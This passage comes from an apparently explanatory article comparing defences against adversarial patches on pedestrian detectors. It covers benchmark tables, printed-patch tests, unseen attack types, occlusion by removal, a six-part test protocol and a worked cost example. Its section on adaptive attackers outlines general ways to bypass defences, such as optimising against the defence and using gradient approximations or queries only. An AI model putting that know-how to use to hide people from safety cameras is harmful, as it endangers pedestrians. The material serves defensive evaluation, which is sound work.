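| Jedi | Finds regions with high entropy | 58.9 | 19.0 |
| Z-Mask | Finds unusually strong internal features | 56.7 | 6.4 |
| DIFFender | Generative diffusion model | 56.2 | 12.0 |
| None | – | 30.7 | – |

The first three are too close to rank by their means, especially without confidence intervals. NutNet has the best worst-case result and is among the fastest, whereas PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for live video.

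YOLOv7 was an exception to the average. Its AP was 65.1 without any defence, but fell to 63.7 with NutNet and 56.5 with DIFFender. A developer therefore can't choose a defence from the overall ranking without testing it on the product's own detector.

Locating patches accurately didn't guarantee good protection. NAPGuard located them best, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, which located them with only average accuracy. Tests should therefore measure whether the detector finds the person as well as how accurately the defence locates the patch.

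Zheng and colleagues tested the two certified methods separately, with one or two patches from a single attack. With one patch and YOLOv3, ObjectSeeker reached an AP of 69.2, compared with 87.4 for NutNet and 32.2 with no defence. This comparison covers only one known attack, so it does not reflect the other patch patterns that ObjectSeeker is proven to withstand.

### Printed patches

For a physical test, Zheng and colleagues printed 30 of the patches and photographed them with a phone at 3, 6 and 9 metres, at five light levels and from many angles. The test has 540 frames, or 18 per patch, which is just over one for each combination of distance and light level, so its results for single conditions are rough.

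The patches weakened with distance, with AP for people rising from about 60 at the shortest distance to 85 at 9 metres. The defences did worst within 30° of straight ahead, where the patch is clearest to the camera. Local gradients smoothing and NAPGuard still removed printed patches effectively, but PAD lost the advantage it had in digital tests and fell behind many of the other methods. PAD found the patches, but it also tended to mistake people for patches and black them out.

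PAD's compression cue is weaker on printed patches, which may have contributed. PAD then has to rely more on how unrelated a region looks to its surroundings, and a person in a bright coat against a grey wall could also look unrelated.

### Attackers who adapt

An attacker who knows about a defence can include it in the optimisation. Penalising sharp changes more heavily is enough against local gradients smoothing. Against a patch detector, the attacker can lower the detection scores for the patch and the person together. If part of the defence has no useful gradient, as with JPEG's rounding, the attacker can run the real defence forwards and use a smooth approximation to calculate how to change each pixel. Naseer and colleagues found local gradients smoothing more resistant to this approximation than the other defences they tried, but Zheng and colleagues' adaptive attack bypassed it more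 easily.

Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks easily bypassed SAC but hardly affected PAD. They attribute PAD's resistance partly to the complexity of the Segment Anything Model, which makes gradients hard to optimise. This resistance is weak evidence of security because a different attack may not need those gradients, so a tester should also try an attack that relies only on queries. There is better reason to expect Jedi and Z-Mask to resist adaptive attacks, because they detect properties that help a patch work. An attacker who suppresses those properties to avoid detection also weakens the attack.

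### Patch types missing from the training data

Defences that learn from examples can fail on a new kind of patch. Zheng and colleagues retrained three defences on APDE and tested them on two types of attack that APDE does not include. The table shows AP50 for detecting people before and after retraining.

| Unseen attack | SAC | Ad-YOLO | NAPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvCloak | 4.2 → 71.3 | 18.3 → 22.4 | 52.2 → 73.2 |
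| AdvTshirt | 34.3 → 64.5 | 8.2 → 37.5 | 50.2 → 70.9 |

More varied training helped even with unseen patches, though Ad-YOLO remained weak. A test should therefore exclude whole families of attack from training, because excluding only some of the images would let the defence train on the same patterns used in the test.

In Zheng and colleagues' data, defences improved detection little against natural-looking patches, such as pictures of dogs, which are reputed to be the hardest to stop. But these patches were also weaker to begin with. PAD raised AP from 73.5 to 83.2 against GNAP, a natural-looking patch, and from 36.6 to 73.6 against the more conspicuous T-SEA patch, so even with PAD the detector worked better against GNAP.

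### How a defence can cause occlusion

Filling a patch with black stops the pattern from influencing the detector, but it doesn't reveal the body behind it. Even a perfect removal defence therefore gives the detector the same image as a plain black control patch would. If the detector misses 20% of people with that control, it will still miss about 20% with the defence. Zheng and colleagues found that defences located large patches more easily but protected the detector less well against them. Occlusion probably explains part of this, since removing a large patch leaves less of the person to detect.

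If the defence removes too much of the image, it hides more of the person than the patch did. If it wrongly removes a rucksack, a logo or a high-visibility vest, it hides part of someone who isn't attacking the detector. When a pedestrian is already half hidden by a car, even a small false removal could cover the only visible part.

Compression may add to these errors. H.264 often encodes a moving pedestrian more coarsely than the static background, so the two differ in image quality even without a patch. PAD's compression cue could respond to that difference.

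### A fair test

A test of a defence needs six parts, each run with and without it on the same images:

1. **Clean images.** Measure recall and false detections at the working threshold. The images should include posters, patterned clothing and anything else that resembles a patch.
2. **Known attacks.** Use patches optimised for the product's detector, with grey, noise and ordinary-picture controls.
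3. **An attacker who knows the defence.** Optimise new patches against the complete system, both with gradients and with queries only, and report the worst result.
4. **Unseen patch types.** Keep at least two families of attack out of training and tuning.
5. **Running time.** Measure the average and the slowest frames on the product's own processor.
6. **Degraded images.** Repeat parts 1 and 2 with compressed, small and partly hidden people, especially near the operating limits, where the detector has little recall to lose.

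The clean test needs to be large. Suppose that, of all the pedestrians in the test, a defence makes the detector miss 0.7% that it had found and find 0.2% that it had missed, a net loss of half a percentage point. A paired comparison would need about 1,400 pedestrians to distinguish that loss from chance. Jing and colleagues measured PAD's clean mAP on 288 images.

### When halving attack success increases misses

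In an invented example, 100,000 ordinary pedestrians and 100 people wearing patches pass a camera in a year. A defence cuts the attack success rate from 80% to 40% but raises the miss rate for ordinary pedestrians from 5.0% to 5.5%.

| | Ordinary pedestrians missed | Patch wearers missed | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the defence | 5,000 | 80 | 5,080 |
| With the defence | 5,500 | 40 | 5,540 |

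The defence prevents 40 misses but causes 500 others. It would reduce the total number of misses only if more than 1,250 patch wearers passed for every 100,000 ordinary pedestrians. A camera that needs to warn a driver about every pedestrian is therefore safer without the defence.

Whether the defence is worthwhile can also depend on how serious each miss is. In this example, it is worthwhile if missing a patch wearer is more than 12.5 times as serious as missing anyone else. For an alarm on monitored premises, missing an employee may not matter, so the relevant figure is the share of intruders who carry a patch.

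A developer can avoid the extra misses by running the detector on both the original and the cleaned image and keeping the boxes from both, much as ObjectSeeker keeps its full-image boxes. Any pedestrian the detector finds without the defence then stays in the output. This at least doubles the detector's computation and may add false boxes, so the developer must still check the false detection rate on clean images.
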